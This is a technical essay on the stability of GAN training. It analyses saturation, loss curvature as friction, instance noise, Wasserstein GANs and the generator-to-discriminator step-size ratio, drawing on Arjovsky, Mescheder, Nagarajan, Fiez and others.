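Goodfellow and colleagues described saturation as a problem of early training, when generated samples are still poor. Arjovsky and Bottou argued in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) that it can occur at any stage, even when the samples look good.

A generator usually turns a short vector of random numbers into an image with many more pixel values. "Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" proves that, for common network designs, the generator's outputs lie on a collection of surfaces with no more dimensions than the random vector, so they fill none of the volume of image space. Real images probably also lie on a low-dimensional surface. Two such surfaces will almost never coincide over a whole region, because an arbitrarily small random shift of each leaves them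 either apart or crossing in a set that has probability zero under both distributions. There is therefore a perfect discriminator, which outputs 1 on almost every real sample and 0 on almost every generated one, and is constant in a small neighbourhood of each. The generator learns only from the discriminator's slope at generated samples, and for this perfect discriminator that slope is zero.

The same conclusion follows from the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had shown that, against the best discriminator, L equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that runs from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 for distributions with no overlap. For distributions on two surfaces that do not line up, the divergence is log 2 however close the surfaces are, so moving them closer does not reduce it. The Dirac-GAN has the same defect. The highest L that its discriminator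 can approach is −log 2 at every θ except 0, where it drops to −log 4, so moving θ closer to 0 does not reduce this value until θ reaches 0.

Real discriminators only approximate the perfect one. Suppose that the value and slope of D together differ from those of the perfect discriminator by less than ε, and that M bounds the root-mean-square sensitivity of the generated samples to the generator's parameters. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the generator's gradient under the saturating loss is then smaller than

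Mε/(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.01 this is about 1% of M.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) measured how the generator's gradient changes as the discriminator improves. They trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN for images, for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the data), then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator from epoch 25, whose samples were already good. Over 4,000 iterations, the norm of the generator's gradient fell by up to five orders of magnitude. The experiment shows what happens when the discriminator gets far ahead, but it doesn't establish that the discriminator gets that far ahead in ordinary training, where the generator is updated after every discriminator step or every few.

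### What the non-saturating loss changes

When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated the experiment with −log D, the gradients grew quickly and became noisier. Using them for updates made the samples clearly worse. To explain this, they modelled the discriminator as a perfect one with independent Gaussian errors in its value and slope. The gradient of −log D divides the slope by the value, and the ratio of two independent Gaussian errors follows a Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite.

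Arjovsky and Bottou concede that the independence assumption is too strong, and for an ordinary discriminator it fails in an important way. Since D = σ(s), the value and the slope of D shrink together, and their ratio is (1 − D) times the slope of the logit. Nothing is divided by a number close to zero. The gradient can still grow, but only because training makes the logit steeper. The Dirac-GAN reproduces both of their measurements. With the generator held at θ = 1 and an increasingly steep discriminator, the size of its gradient is:

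| ψ | D at the generated point | Gradient, saturating | Gradient, non-saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 4.97 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 10.0 |

The saturating and non-saturating gradients both point toward the data. The saturating gradient barely moves the generator, while the non-saturating gradient can move it far past the data unless the step size shrinks to match.

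Arjovsky and Bottou also worked out which quantity a −log D step lowers when the discriminator is optimal and the two distributions have overlapping densities. It is

KL(p_gen ‖ p_data) − 2 JSD(p_gen ‖ p_data),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) under p. They considered the minus sign an apparent fault, because taken alone the second term pushes the two distributions apart. The combination does not. Writing m for the equal mixture of p_gen and p_data and collecting the logarithms turns the whole expression into 2 KL(m ‖ p_data), which is never negative and is zero only when the generator matches the data.

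They also observe, correctly, that under this formula the loss penalizes implausible samples much more than omissions. A generator that reproduces one half of the data perfectly and leaves out the other half has a loss of only 0.26, while one that puts any probability where there is no data has an infinite loss. This fits the tendency of GANs to produce convincing samples that cover only part of the data. However, the formula describes how the generator would move if the discriminator were optimal, and doesn't show whether training the two networks together converges.

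### Curvature as friction

Close to the equilibrium, only the first two derivatives of f at zero matter. For the logarithmic loss they are f′(0) = ½ and f″(0) = −¼. The first sets the strength of the coupling b. The second gives the discriminator its curvature,

c = −2f″(0) · E(∂s/∂ψ)² = ½ E(∂s/∂ψ)²,

where the average runs over the real data. In words, c measures how much the logits of real samples change when the discriminator's parameter changes.

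The generator's curvature a is zero at this equilibrium, so the gradient flow of the local quadratic model becomes

d²x/dt² = −b²x − c · dx/dt.

These dynamics are those of the weight on a spring again, now with friction. The squared radius x² + y² changes at the rate −2cy², so it falls whenever the discriminator is away from its equilibrium value, y = 0. The decrease pauses when y = 0, but the coupling immediately moves y away from zero and the decrease resumes. A linear loss has f″ = 0 and therefore no friction.

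Away from the equilibrium, the curvature of the logarithm also affects the generator, where the saturating loss reduces stability. In the Dirac-GAN, the second derivative of L is −θ²D(1 − D) in the discriminator's parameter and −ψ²D(1 − D) in the generator's. This downward curvature damps the discriminator, which ascends L, but destabilizes the generator, which descends it. The two effects cancel exactly over one circle, so the full Dirac-GAN keeps its radius despite the curved loss. Nagarajan and Kolter show that downward curvature in the generator's parameters is common in GANs, even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. Standard theorems that assume the loss curves upward for the generator and downward for the discriminator therefore don't apply.

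With the non-saturating loss, the generator's own objective curves upward, so both players are damped. The squared radius of the Dirac-GAN then changes at the rate

−2θψ tanh(θψ/2),

which is never positive. Mescheder and colleagues prove that this flow does reach the equilibrium, but extremely slowly. By their approximate solution, the radius shrinks like √(8/t). Reaching a radius of 0.1 takes about 800 units of time, and reaching 0.01 takes about 80,000. The damping fades as the players approach the equilibrium, whereas simultaneous updates expand the radius by a fixed percentage per round, so with simultaneous updates the players still fail to converge.

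### The local stability theorem, premise by premise

Nagarajan and Kolter turned the friction argument into a theorem about GANs with any number of parameters. It has four premises.

1. At the equilibrium, the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator's logit is 0 on all the data. Both networks must also be expressive enough that no worse equilibrium lies nearby. (A second version of the theorem covers generators that cannot reproduce the data, but only for discriminators that are linear in their parameters.)
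2. The loss satisfies f′(0) ≠ 0 and f″(0) < 0. This is the only premise about the loss function. The logarithm satisfies it and the linear loss does not.
3. Every direction in parameter space either matters or leads to an equally good equilibrium. For the discriminator, the test is the mean squared logit on real data, which must either curve upward along a direction or stay constant along it. For the generator, the same must hold for the squared length of the gradient that its samples produce in the equilibrium discriminator. The constant directions are there because many settings of a network's weights compute the same function.
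4. Every generator close to the equilibrium has the same support as the data, meaning that its samples cover exactly the same region.

Under these premises, the gradient flow converges exponentially to the equilibrium, or to an equivalent one nearby, from any starting point close enough to it. For the logarithmic loss, each complex-conjugate pair of eigenvalues has a real part of at most −κ/4, where κ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the matrix E(∇s ∇sᵀ), averaged over real data, and ∇s is the gradient of the logit with respect to the discriminator's parameters. The guaranteed damping therefore depends on the parameter direction that changes the logit on real data least, among those that change it at all.

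The theorem holds even though, with a = 0, nothing directly keeps the generator in place. If the generator drifts, the discriminator moves in response, which creates a gradient that brings the generator back. Damping on the discriminator prevents the two from circling forever.

The logarithm stabilises the game in a small example from Nagarajan and Kolter. The data are spread uniformly over the interval from −1 to 1, the generator multiplies a random number from the same interval by θ, and the discriminator's logit at a point u is ψu². The equilibrium is θ = 1 and ψ = 0. For the logarithmic loss, the formulas above give c = 0.1 and |b| = 1/3, so the eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.33i and each rotation around the equilibrium reduces the players' distance from it by about 60%. Changing only the loss, from logarithmic to linear, gives c = 0 and eigenvalues of ±0.67i. In Nagarajan and Kolter's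 plots, the system converges with the logarithmic loss and orbits the equilibrium with the linear loss.

### Why thin data remove the friction

The example with uniform data violates the fourth premise, because a generator with θ = 1.1 puts some of its samples outside the interval that contains the data. The system is still stable, so mismatched supports do not by themselves cause instability. Nagarajan and Kolter give a weaker version of the premise that allows mismatched supports under two conditions. The equilibrium discriminator must output a logit of 0 on the samples of all nearby generators too, and any change to the discriminator that has no effect on the real data must have no effect on those samples.

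The Dirac-GAN violates the second condition because changing ψ does not affect the logit of the real data but changes the logit ψθ of any generated point θ other than 0. This removes the friction but leaves the coupling at its full strength of ½. Nagarajan and Kolter include this counterexample in their paper and credit Lars Mescheder with finding it.

The same reasoning underlies Mescheder and colleagues' argument about images that lie on a thin surface. In a direction off the surface, the generator's distance from it and the discriminator's slope behave much like the two parameters of a Dirac-GAN. Along the surface, where the data vary, the logarithm can still provide friction. The argument holds only if the discriminator is flexible enough to change its slope off the surface without changing its scores on it, which is plausible for a large network.

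Real data may be thin without being infinitely thin. If the data in the Dirac-GAN have variance v instead of sitting at one point, and the generator shifts a cloud of the same shape, then c = v/2 and the eigenvalues are

λ = −v/4 ± √(v²/16 − ¼).

The friction is proportional to the square of the data's thickness. *Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics* (Nie and Patel, 2018) derives these eigenvalues for Gaussian data in any number of dimensions and examines how many rounds training would take. With v = 0.01, the imaginary part is 200 times the real part. Simultaneous updates diverge for any step size above 0.02, and even with the best step size they need about 184,000 rounds to bring the players ten times closer to the equilibrium. Alternating updates with a step size of 0.2 need about 4,600 rounds. A researcher watching the run could easily conclude that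 the equilibrium is unstable, although it is stable in the sense of the theorem.

Nie and Patel also found the opposite problem, too much friction, in the same model. Its discriminator is linear and has no constant term, so if the mean of the data is 10 from the origin, the logits are very sensitive to changes along that direction and c is about 50. One eigenvalue is then about −50, which requires simultaneous step sizes below 0.04. The other is about −0.005, so each tenfold reduction in the error takes more than 11,000 rounds. Centring the data fixes this problem but not the lack of friction in the thin directions. The two problems can occur together, and Nie and Patel show that several earlier corrections to the updates reduce one while making the other worse.

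*The Numerics of GANs* had already reported eigenvalues very close to the imaginary axis in a GAN trained on narrow Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. Mescheder and colleagues attribute these eigenvalues to the narrowness of the clusters.

### Restoring the friction with noise

Instance noise should help if training is unstable because the data lie near a low-dimensional set. It adds independent Gaussian noise to every real and generated sample before the discriminator receives it, which spreads the samples out in every direction. Because the noise has the same distribution for real and generated samples, a generator that matches the data is still an equilibrium.

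In the Dirac-GAN, noise with variance v moves each real sample from 0 to a random point u, where the logit is ψu. Real and generated samples at the equilibrium each contribute f″(0) · E(u²) = −v/4 to the second derivative of L in ψ. Together they give −v/2, so c = v/2. This is the same c as for data that have variance v to begin with, and Mescheder and colleagues obtain the same eigenvalues, which for a general loss are

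λ = f″(0)v ± √(f″(0)²v² − f′(0)²).

The rotation stops when the noise variance reaches |f′(0)/f″(0)|, where the expression under the root is zero. For the logarithmic loss, this critical variance is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.4.

| Noise variance v | Eigenvalues of the flow | Behaviour near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | circles with constant radius |
| 0.01 | −0.0025 ± 0.5i | radius shrinks by 3% per turn |
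| 0.5 | −0.125 ± 0.48i | radius shrinks by 80% per turn |
| 2 | −0.5 (twice) | no rotation, fastest return |
| 10 | −0.05 and −4.95 | no rotation, slow return |

At the critical variance, simultaneous updates with a step size of 2 make both eigenvalues of the update zero, so the players converge quadratically. Once they are close, each round roughly squares the remaining error. Noise above the critical variance slows convergence. The value of 2 holds for equal step sizes and this parametrisation, so it isn't a recommended setting for image GANs, where the noise also hides detail finer than itself. The ratio |f′(0)/f″(0)| shows that the method depends on the curvature of the loss. With a linear loss, f″(0) is zero and no amount of noise produces friction.

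Arjovsky and Bottou had recommended noise for a different reason. Blurred distributions overlap, so a perfect discriminator no longer exists and the Jensen–Shannon divergence responds when the generator moves closer to the data. They prove that the distance between the original, unblurred distributions is at most

2√V + 2C√JSD,

where V is the total variance of the noise, the divergence is between the blurred distributions, and C is the diameter of a ball that contains them. The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Lowering the divergence while gradually reducing the noise therefore forces the generator toward the data. Arjovsky and Bottou add a practical condition: the generator's gradient has to pass through noisy samples as well. Otherwise the generator can exploit errors of the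 discriminator at points that the noisy training data almost never hit.

The two explanations concern different parts of training. Overlap restores the generator's gradient when the discriminator is far ahead, and friction stops the players from circling near the equilibrium. If noise stabilises a full network, we cannot tell from that alone which problem the network had.

### The Wasserstein GAN as a test case

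*Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the logarithm with the linear loss and limited how steep the discriminator's output may be. It reported more stable learning and an end to problems such as mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. Because the method has no logarithm, it can separate the logarithm's effects from those of any adversarial loss.

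For the Dirac-GAN, the linear loss is L = −ψθ, with ψ restricted to between −1 and 1. When the discriminator is fully trained, the generator's loss is |θ|, which slopes toward the data equally steeply at every distance. With the logarithmic loss, it would instead be a constant −log 2. Saturation is therefore a defect of the logarithm that the linear loss removes.

The players in a Wasserstein GAN still circle. These GANs are usually trained with a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step, and Mescheder and colleagues prove that, with a constant step size, neither simultaneous nor alternating updates of this kind generally converge on the Dirac-GAN. The best discriminator is ψ = −1 when the generated point θ lies to the right of the data and ψ = 1 when it lies to the left. The discriminator therefore has to jump between these values as θ passes through zero, where its gradient,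 −θ, is weakest. Once the orbit fits inside the permitted range of ψ, the limit on steepness has no effect and the players are in the pure coupling game with |b| = 1. Mescheder and colleagues allow that training might converge if the discriminator were kept exactly optimal or trained on a faster timescale.

The result for the original counterexample, the Dirac-GAN, also holds for losses other than the logarithm. For any continuously differentiable f whose slope is never zero, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are ±f′(0)i and the zero-sum gradient flow follows circles. Choosing another f changes the speed of rotation, but the curvature f″(0) has no effect because the data have zero width, which makes the curvature term vanish. When the data fill the space, the curvature matters and the comparison favours the logarithm. The unregularised original GAN, with no added penalty or noise, converges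 locally under Nagarajan and Kolter's premises, whereas the Wasserstein GAN can circle forever.

The claim that logarithmic losses are unstable is therefore partly right about the saturating version. Its gradient vanishes when the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, and because the loss is unbounded below, it does not slow the generator when the discriminator lags behind. The non-saturating version avoids both problems but produces large gradients when the discriminator is steep. Persistent circling on thin data also occurs with other losses, and the logarithm reduces it where the data are thick enough for curvature to matter.

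## When one player overpowers the other

Yadav and colleagues' other explanation for instability is that one player can overpower the other. They picture training as alternate steps down and up a saddle-shaped surface. If the steps down are much stronger than the steps up, the parameters "slide off" the edge, the loss falls toward minus infinity and the network suddenly collapses. They add that an overpowering maximisation step also drives the parameters to extreme values. They call this view intuitive and give no condition for when it applies. The local quadratic model gives one, which depends on the curvature of the loss as well as the strength of the players.

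A marble on a saddle rolls off along the line that slopes down. In the game that line is the y axis, and only the discriminator moves along it, always uphill. The generator moves along the x axis, where an ordinary saddle (a > 0) rises on both sides. To see what unequal step sizes do, let the generator move at the speed of its gradient and the discriminator at τ = β/α times the speed of its own:

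dx/dt = −ax − by

dy/dt = τ(bx − cy)

The Jacobian has trace −(a + τc) and determinant τ(ac + b²). If a and c are both positive, the trace is negative and the determinant positive for every τ, so nearby paths always return to the saddle. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proves this for any number of parameters. With small enough steps, neither player can therefore drive the other away from a saddle where the loss curves upward along the generator's axis and downward along the discriminator's. The generator can escape only if the loss is flat or curves downward along its axis, or if the steps are too large for the flow to describe the training accurately.

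### A hundredfold advantage without friction

In the pure coupling game, L = bxy, stability depends only on the product of the two players' step sizes. A larger step for one player therefore doesn't affect stability if the other player's step shrinks in proportion. This holds even though the loss is linear in the generator's parameter x, so the generator could lower it without limit if y stayed fixed at a nonzero value, and runaway movement seems most likely in that situation.

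Take b = 1 and start at x = 0, y = 1. With α = β = 0.1, alternating updates carry the generator about 1 unit from the saddle point before it turns back. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, which have the same product, they carry it about 10 units. In the first eight rounds the loss falls to nearly −5, compared with nearly −0.5 for equal steps. The discriminator's gradient is bx, so its updates grow as the generator moves away, and after about 16 rounds y changes sign and the generator starts back. Anyone who recorded only the first eight rounds would wrongly think that the generator was diverging.

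The ratio of 100 to 1 stretches the orbit by only its square root, 10 to 1. Whatever the ratio, the orbit is still the closed ellipse of the earlier section under alternating updates, and it still spirals outward under simultaneous updates. A stronger generator or discriminator can destabilise the alternating version only by raising p to 4 or more.

### Friction on the discriminator's side only

GANs with sufficiently thick data have a = 0 and c > 0 at the equilibrium where the generator matches the data. The flow is then stable for every τ, but training with finite steps is stable only under certain conditions. A real 2×2 matrix has both eigenvalues inside the unit circle exactly when its determinant is below 1 and the absolute value of its trace is below 1 plus the determinant.

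A simultaneous round has the rows (1, −αb) and (βb, 1 − βc), with trace 2 − βc and determinant 1 − βc + αβb². The test gives two conditions:

α < c/b²

β(2c − αb²) < 4

An alternating round has trace 2 − βc − αβb² and determinant 1 − βc. The determinant is below 1 for any positive β and c, so only one condition remains:

β(2c + αb²) < 4

The first simultaneous condition defines exactly when the generator overpowers the discriminator, and it doesn't contain β, the discriminator's step. In each round the coupling adds αβb² to the determinant and the friction subtracts βc. Both amounts are proportional to β, so it cancels. If the generator's step α exceeds c/b², no choice of β makes simultaneous training stable. The ratio τ therefore doesn't determine whether this condition holds.

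A Dirac-GAN whose data have a standard deviation of 0.2, instead of sitting at one point, has b = ½ and c = 0.02. With β = 0.1, simultaneous updates converge only for α below 0.08, so even equal steps of 0.1 spiral outward, though only by about 0.025% per round. Alternating updates converge for α up to about 160. At α = 100, the generator's step is a thousand times the discriminator's, and the linear model still predicts convergence, with the error shrinking tenfold about every 2,300 rounds.

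That prediction is local, and with such steps it holds only in a tiny region. The original Dirac-GAN, with all its data at 0, has the same coupling and no friction. When it starts at θ = 0 and ψ = 0.1, with α = 100 and β = 0.1, the linear model keeps θ within 5.2 of the data forever. The full model, with the saturating logarithmic loss, takes θ to 5.0, then −0.5, then −10.2. The discriminator's update in the third round lowers D at the generated point to about 0.0007, and the generator moves by only 0.05 in the fourth. The generator was far too strong, and its own steps have taken it to a point where it has almost no gradient. This looks much more like the collapse that Yadav and colleagues describe than anything the linear model produces, and a test of eigenvalues at the equilibrium would miss it.

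### A saddle that only a fast discriminator can hold

Suppose now that the loss curves downward along the generator's axis, so a < 0. With y fixed at 0 the loss is (a/2)x², and the generator really does run downhill, faster and faster. Whether it gets away depends on the discriminator. The determinant is positive if ac + b² > 0, and the trace is negative if

τ > −a/c.

Here −a is the rate at which the generator alone would diverge, and τc is the rate at which the discriminator converges to its best response. The flow is stable when τc is greater than −a.

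For a = −1, b = 2 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 2.

| τ | Eigenvalues of the flow | Motion near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.74 and 0.24 | leaves without turning back |
| 1 | 0.25 ± 1.85i | spirals outward, distance × 2.3 per turn |
| 2 | ±2.65i | closed orbits |
| 4 | −0.5 ± 3.71i | spirals inward, distance ÷ 2.3 per turn |
| 100 | −8.7 and −40.3 | returns without rotation |

The top row shows a literal slide, which happens only when the discriminator is at least about fifteen times slower than the generator. Between that ratio and the threshold, the players also move away from the equilibrium, but in widening loops, and the loss rises as well as falls. A researcher would probably call that oscillation rather than collapse, although the cause is the same, a discriminator that responds too slowly.

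Finite step sizes change these limits. At τ = 4, simultaneous updates converge only for α below 1/14 (about 0.07), while alternating updates converge up to about 0.42. Alternation also slightly lowers the required ratio, from −a/c to (−a/c)/(1 − αa), because the discriminator's update uses the generator's newest position. With α = 0.1, the required ratio falls from 2 to 1.82.

### Equilibria for a leader and a follower

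The point x = y = 0 in this example is not a Nash equilibrium, since the generator gains by moving away while y stays at 0. It is still a sensible solution if the discriminator gets to reply. For a given x, the discriminator's best choice is y = bx/c, and putting this into L gives

½(a + b²/c)x².

With the numbers above this is 3.5x², which is lowest at x = 0, so a generator that takes the discriminator's reply into account cannot lower its loss by moving away. Economists call such a solution a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Fiez and Ratliff use a local version, the differential Stackelberg equilibrium, where both gradients are zero, the loss curves strictly downward in the discriminator's parameters, and the loss after the discriminator's best reply curves strictly upward in the generator's. In the quadratic model the two curvature conditions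 are c > 0 and a + b²/c > 0.

Their main theorem extends the threshold −a/c to games with any number of parameters. At a point where both gradients vanish and neither of the two curvatures is degenerate, the flow is stable for every ratio above some finite τ* if and only if the point is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Earlier work had established this only for an infinite ratio, which can't be used in practice.

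Fiez and Ratliff also compute τ* exactly. As τ changes, a stable point can lose stability only when eigenvalues reach the imaginary axis, where some pair of them adds up to zero. Fiez and Ratliff therefore construct a matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums of all pairs. Its determinant is, in effect, a polynomial in τ, and τ* is the largest positive root, or zero if there is none. With one parameter per player, the sum of the two eigenvalues is the trace, and the root is −a/c again. Their first example has two parameters per player but splits into two separate games with one parameter per player. One is an ordinary saddle, and the other has a = −v and c = v/2 for some positive v, which gives a threshold of 2. In their simulation, the players cycled at τ = 2 and converged at 2.5, 3, 5 and 10.

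A high ratio also removes bad solutions. In Fiez and Ratliff's second example, one pair of parameters has a = v/2 and c = −v/4, so the discriminator sits at a minimum along its own axis instead of a maximum. A fast generator holds it there, but once τ exceeds 2, the discriminator escapes. This is desirable because the point was not a useful equilibrium. (The paper's text gives the stable range as 0 to 2, but the eigenvalues it lists put the lower end at 0.5, because of the game's other pair, which has a = −v/4 and c = v/2.) The escape is the exact mirror image of the slide-off. An overpowering discriminator destabilises a point only if the point is not a maximum for the discriminator, at least while its steps are short.

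None of this determines which equilibrium the players reach when they start far away. Fiez and Ratliff also tested a game with several stable equilibria. Players starting at (−10, −2) reached an equilibrium near (10.6, −9.0) when τ was 1, but a much closer one near (−11.0, −11.0) at the larger ratios tested.

The theorem has limited relevance to GANs. At an equilibrium where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator outputs ½ around them, a is 0, so the threshold −a/c is also 0. Fiez and Ratliff show that, with a penalty on the discriminator's gradients and some regularity assumptions, such an equilibrium is stable for every positive ratio τ. A ratio above 1 can be necessary only at other equilibria, such as those where the generator cannot reproduce the data exactly and the loss curves downward in some of the generator's parameters.

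### The worst case

*On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) establishes how large the ratio τ must be when the curvatures are unknown, for simultaneous updates near a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Let K be an upper bound on all curvatures and couplings, let m be the smallest curvature of the discriminator, and let κ = K/m. For every κ of at least 2, there is a game in which the updates do not converge at any step size if τ is κ or less. If τ is above κ, the updates converge in every game with these constants when the steps are small enough.

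Their hard game is L = −(K/2)x² + Kxy − (m/2)y². It has a = −K and c = m, so −a/c = κ, and the worst-case result matches the threshold from the two-parameter model. K limits how fast the generator can diverge, and m sets the slowest rate at which the discriminator can settle.

Li and colleagues report that an earlier guarantee, by Lin and colleagues, used a ratio τ of discriminator to generator step size of order κ². For κ = 100, that would mean a generator 10,000 times slower than the discriminator, whereas a ratio of 2κ, or 200, is enough. The difference matters because the discriminator's curvature limits its step size, so in practice a larger ratio means a slower generator. Beyond 2κ, the bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to τ. In simulations with κ = 100 and four parameters per player, ratios above 200 slowed convergence. With a ratio far below 200, training converged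 faster still in one random game but diverged in another.

The theory predicts both outcomes. The worst case occurs only when the loss curves downward for the generator as steeply as K permits and the discriminator has its weakest curvature. A GAN with a = 0 at its equilibrium is far from that case.

### What makes a player strong

Yadav and colleagues refer to a more "powerful" minimisation but don't say what makes it more powerful. A larger step size, more steps per round and a larger network all seem to make a player stronger, but in different ways.

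Extra discriminator steps behave like a longer step that cannot overshoot. With the generator fixed and 0 < βc < 1, n discriminator steps have exactly the same effect as a single step of size

(1 − (1 − βc)ⁿ)/c.

For small n, the equivalent single step is close to nβ, but it never exceeds 1/c, the step that reaches the best reply. A single gradient step of 2/c or more fails to converge. In the example with a = −1, b = 2, c = 0.5 and α = β = 0.1, the players spiral outward if the discriminator takes one step per round. Two steps are equivalent to a single step of 0.195, which gives a ratio of 1.95, just enough for convergence. With five steps, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 8% per round. With very many steps, the generator effectively descends 3.5x², and its error shrinks by 70% per round. In the pure coupling game, c = 0, so the discriminator has no best reply.

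Each discriminator step also requires a gradient computation. Fiez and Ratliff point out that a larger step size for the discriminator can have a similar local effect to taking more steps, without the additional computation.

Network size affects stability through the coupling between the two networks. If a change to the generator's parameters has no effect on the discriminator's gradient, the discriminator does not respond to it. Fiez and Ratliff prove that stability requires the discriminator to have at least half as many parameters as the generator, for any ratio and any strength of penalty. Their matrix seems to yield a stronger bound, that strict stability requires the discriminator to have at least as many parameters as the generator. When the generator's own block is zero, any generator direction that the coupling matrix maps to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, and such a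 direction must exist whenever the generator has more parameters than the discriminator.

Parameter counts are a poor guide in real networks, however, because many changes to a generator's weights leave its samples unchanged, and the discriminator doesn't need to detect those. It does need to detect every change in the samples. If it can't, the generator is free to drift in the undetected directions, although no gradient pushes it along them. A larger discriminator detects more changes, but the real data may leave some directions in its parameter space unconstrained, so that training again lacks damping, as in the Dirac-GAN.

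The step-size ratio depends on the units of the parameters. Suppose we write a generator weight x as 10x̃ and train x̃. The gradient with respect to x̃ is ten times as large, and each change in x̃ moves x ten times as far, so the same step size moves x 100 times as far. Equal step sizes therefore don't imply equally strong players, and a ratio that works for one pair of networks may not work for another.

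### The two time-scale rule

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues popularized separate step sizes for the generator and discriminator in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). They reasoned that the discriminator can still converge if the generator changes slowly enough not to disturb it much. They added that results may also improve because the discriminator has to learn new patterns before it can pass them to the generator. Their convergence theorem applies a 1997 result by Vivek Borkar and has five premises.

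1. The gradients of both players change at a bounded rate. This excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, as Heusel and colleagues acknowledge.
2. Both step sizes shrink over time. Their sums diverge, the sums of their squares stay finite, and the generator's step becomes negligible compared with the discriminator's.
3. The minibatch errors have mean zero and bounded variance.
4. For every fixed generator, the discriminator converges to a local best reply, which changes at a bounded rate as the generator changes. The generator, facing that reply, also converges.
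5. The parameters stay bounded.

Under these premises, both players converge with probability 1. The fourth premise covers most of the difficulty by assuming that each player would converge if the other behaved in the right way. The fifth assumes that neither player diverges to infinity. The second requires the ratio of the players' step sizes to tend to infinity, but Heusel and colleagues used constant step sizes in their experiments, as Fiez and Ratliff note.

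The paper's premises do not guarantee the local Nash equilibrium in its title. The game with a = −1, b = 2 and c = 0.5 satisfies the fourth premise. The discriminator's reply is y = 4x, which makes the generator return to 0 at the rate 7. The limit is the Stackelberg equilibrium described above, but it is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the generator could still lower L if the discriminator stayed fixed. Fiez and Ratliff make the related objection that the claim holds only for players who start near a Nash equilibrium.

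The fourth premise fails on the Dirac-GAN. For any θ other than 0, a steeper discriminator is always better, so no best slope exists. Mescheder and colleagues tried two time-scale updates there and found that they did not help. This is because the eigenvalues are ±i√τ/2 when the two speeds are in the ratio τ, so a faster discriminator speeds up the rotation and adds no damping. Heusel and colleagues mention that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, can secure their premise. In the Dirac-GAN, a penalty of (μ/2)ψ² does give the discriminator a best slope, but it also adds friction, with c = μ. With this friction, the flow converges at every ratio, including 1.

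Their demonstration on a small problem also has less to do with opposing players than with step sizes and curvature. The loss is (1 + x²)(100 − y²), with noise added to the gradients. Training diverged with equal step sizes of 0.01 and converged slowly with equal step sizes of 0.001. It converged quickly with a step size of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y. At the saddle point of this loss, a is 200, c is 2 and the coupling b is zero, so neither player affects the other there and there is no rotation. A step size of 0.01 for x fails because it is exactly 2/a, the limit for ordinary gradient descent at that curvature. The successful step sizes give αa = βc = 0.02. The hundredfold ratio of step sizes cancels the hundredfold ratio of curvatures, so both players approach the saddle point on the same time scale.

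### Experiments with the ratio

Fiez and Ratliff first tested the ratio on a Dirac-GAN with the penalty (μ/2)ψ². Its eigenvalues are

λ = −τμ/2 ± ½√(τ²μ² − τ),

so rotation stops at τ = 1/μ². The eigenvalue closest to zero sets the final rate of convergence. Measured with the generator's speed held fixed, that rate is:

| Penalty μ | τ = 1 | τ = 4 | τ = 8 | τ = 16 | τ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
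| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the weak penalty, convergence gets faster as the ratio τ increases to about 11, where the rotation is about to stop, and slows as τ increases further. In the experiments, τ = 8 did better than τ = 16, although its path still curled around the equilibrium. With the strong penalty, any ratio above 1 made convergence worse. Once the discriminator closely follows its best response, the generator descends a loss surface with curvature b²/μ, and a faster discriminator cannot increase that curvature.

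Fiez and Ratliff then trained convolutional GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They used the non-saturating loss and a penalty, with weight μ, on the discriminator's gradients at real images. The generator's initial step size was 0.0001 in every run, and only the discriminator's varied. They scored the generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced by Heusel and colleagues, which compares the statistics of real and generated images in the features of a trained image classifier. Lower is better. The figures are averages over three runs, for generators whose weights were averaged over recent updates.

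| Data, penalty, updates | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 4 | τ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, μ = 10, 150,000 | 26.29 | 22.36 | 21.62 | 22.52 |
| CIFAR-10, μ = 1, 150,000 | 24.60 | 21.05 | 19.49 | 20.27 |
| CIFAR-10, μ = 1, 300,000 | 22.40 | 18.50 | 17.72 | 18.45 |
| CelebA, μ = 10, 150,000 | 7.07 | 6.05 | 5.93 | 6.43 |
| CelebA, μ = 1, 150,000 | 7.01 | 5.86 | 5.59 | 5.70 |
| CelebA, μ = 1, 300,000 | 5.72 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 5.21 |

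A ratio of 4 is best in every row, and most of the gain comes from raising the ratio from 1 to 2. Fiez and Ratliff see the same pattern as in the Dirac-GAN, where a moderate ratio works best and the weaker penalty gives better results. On CIFAR-10, averaging the weights over a longer window helped most when the ratio was 1. This fits the idea that a higher ratio damps some rotation, since averaging also cancels rotation.

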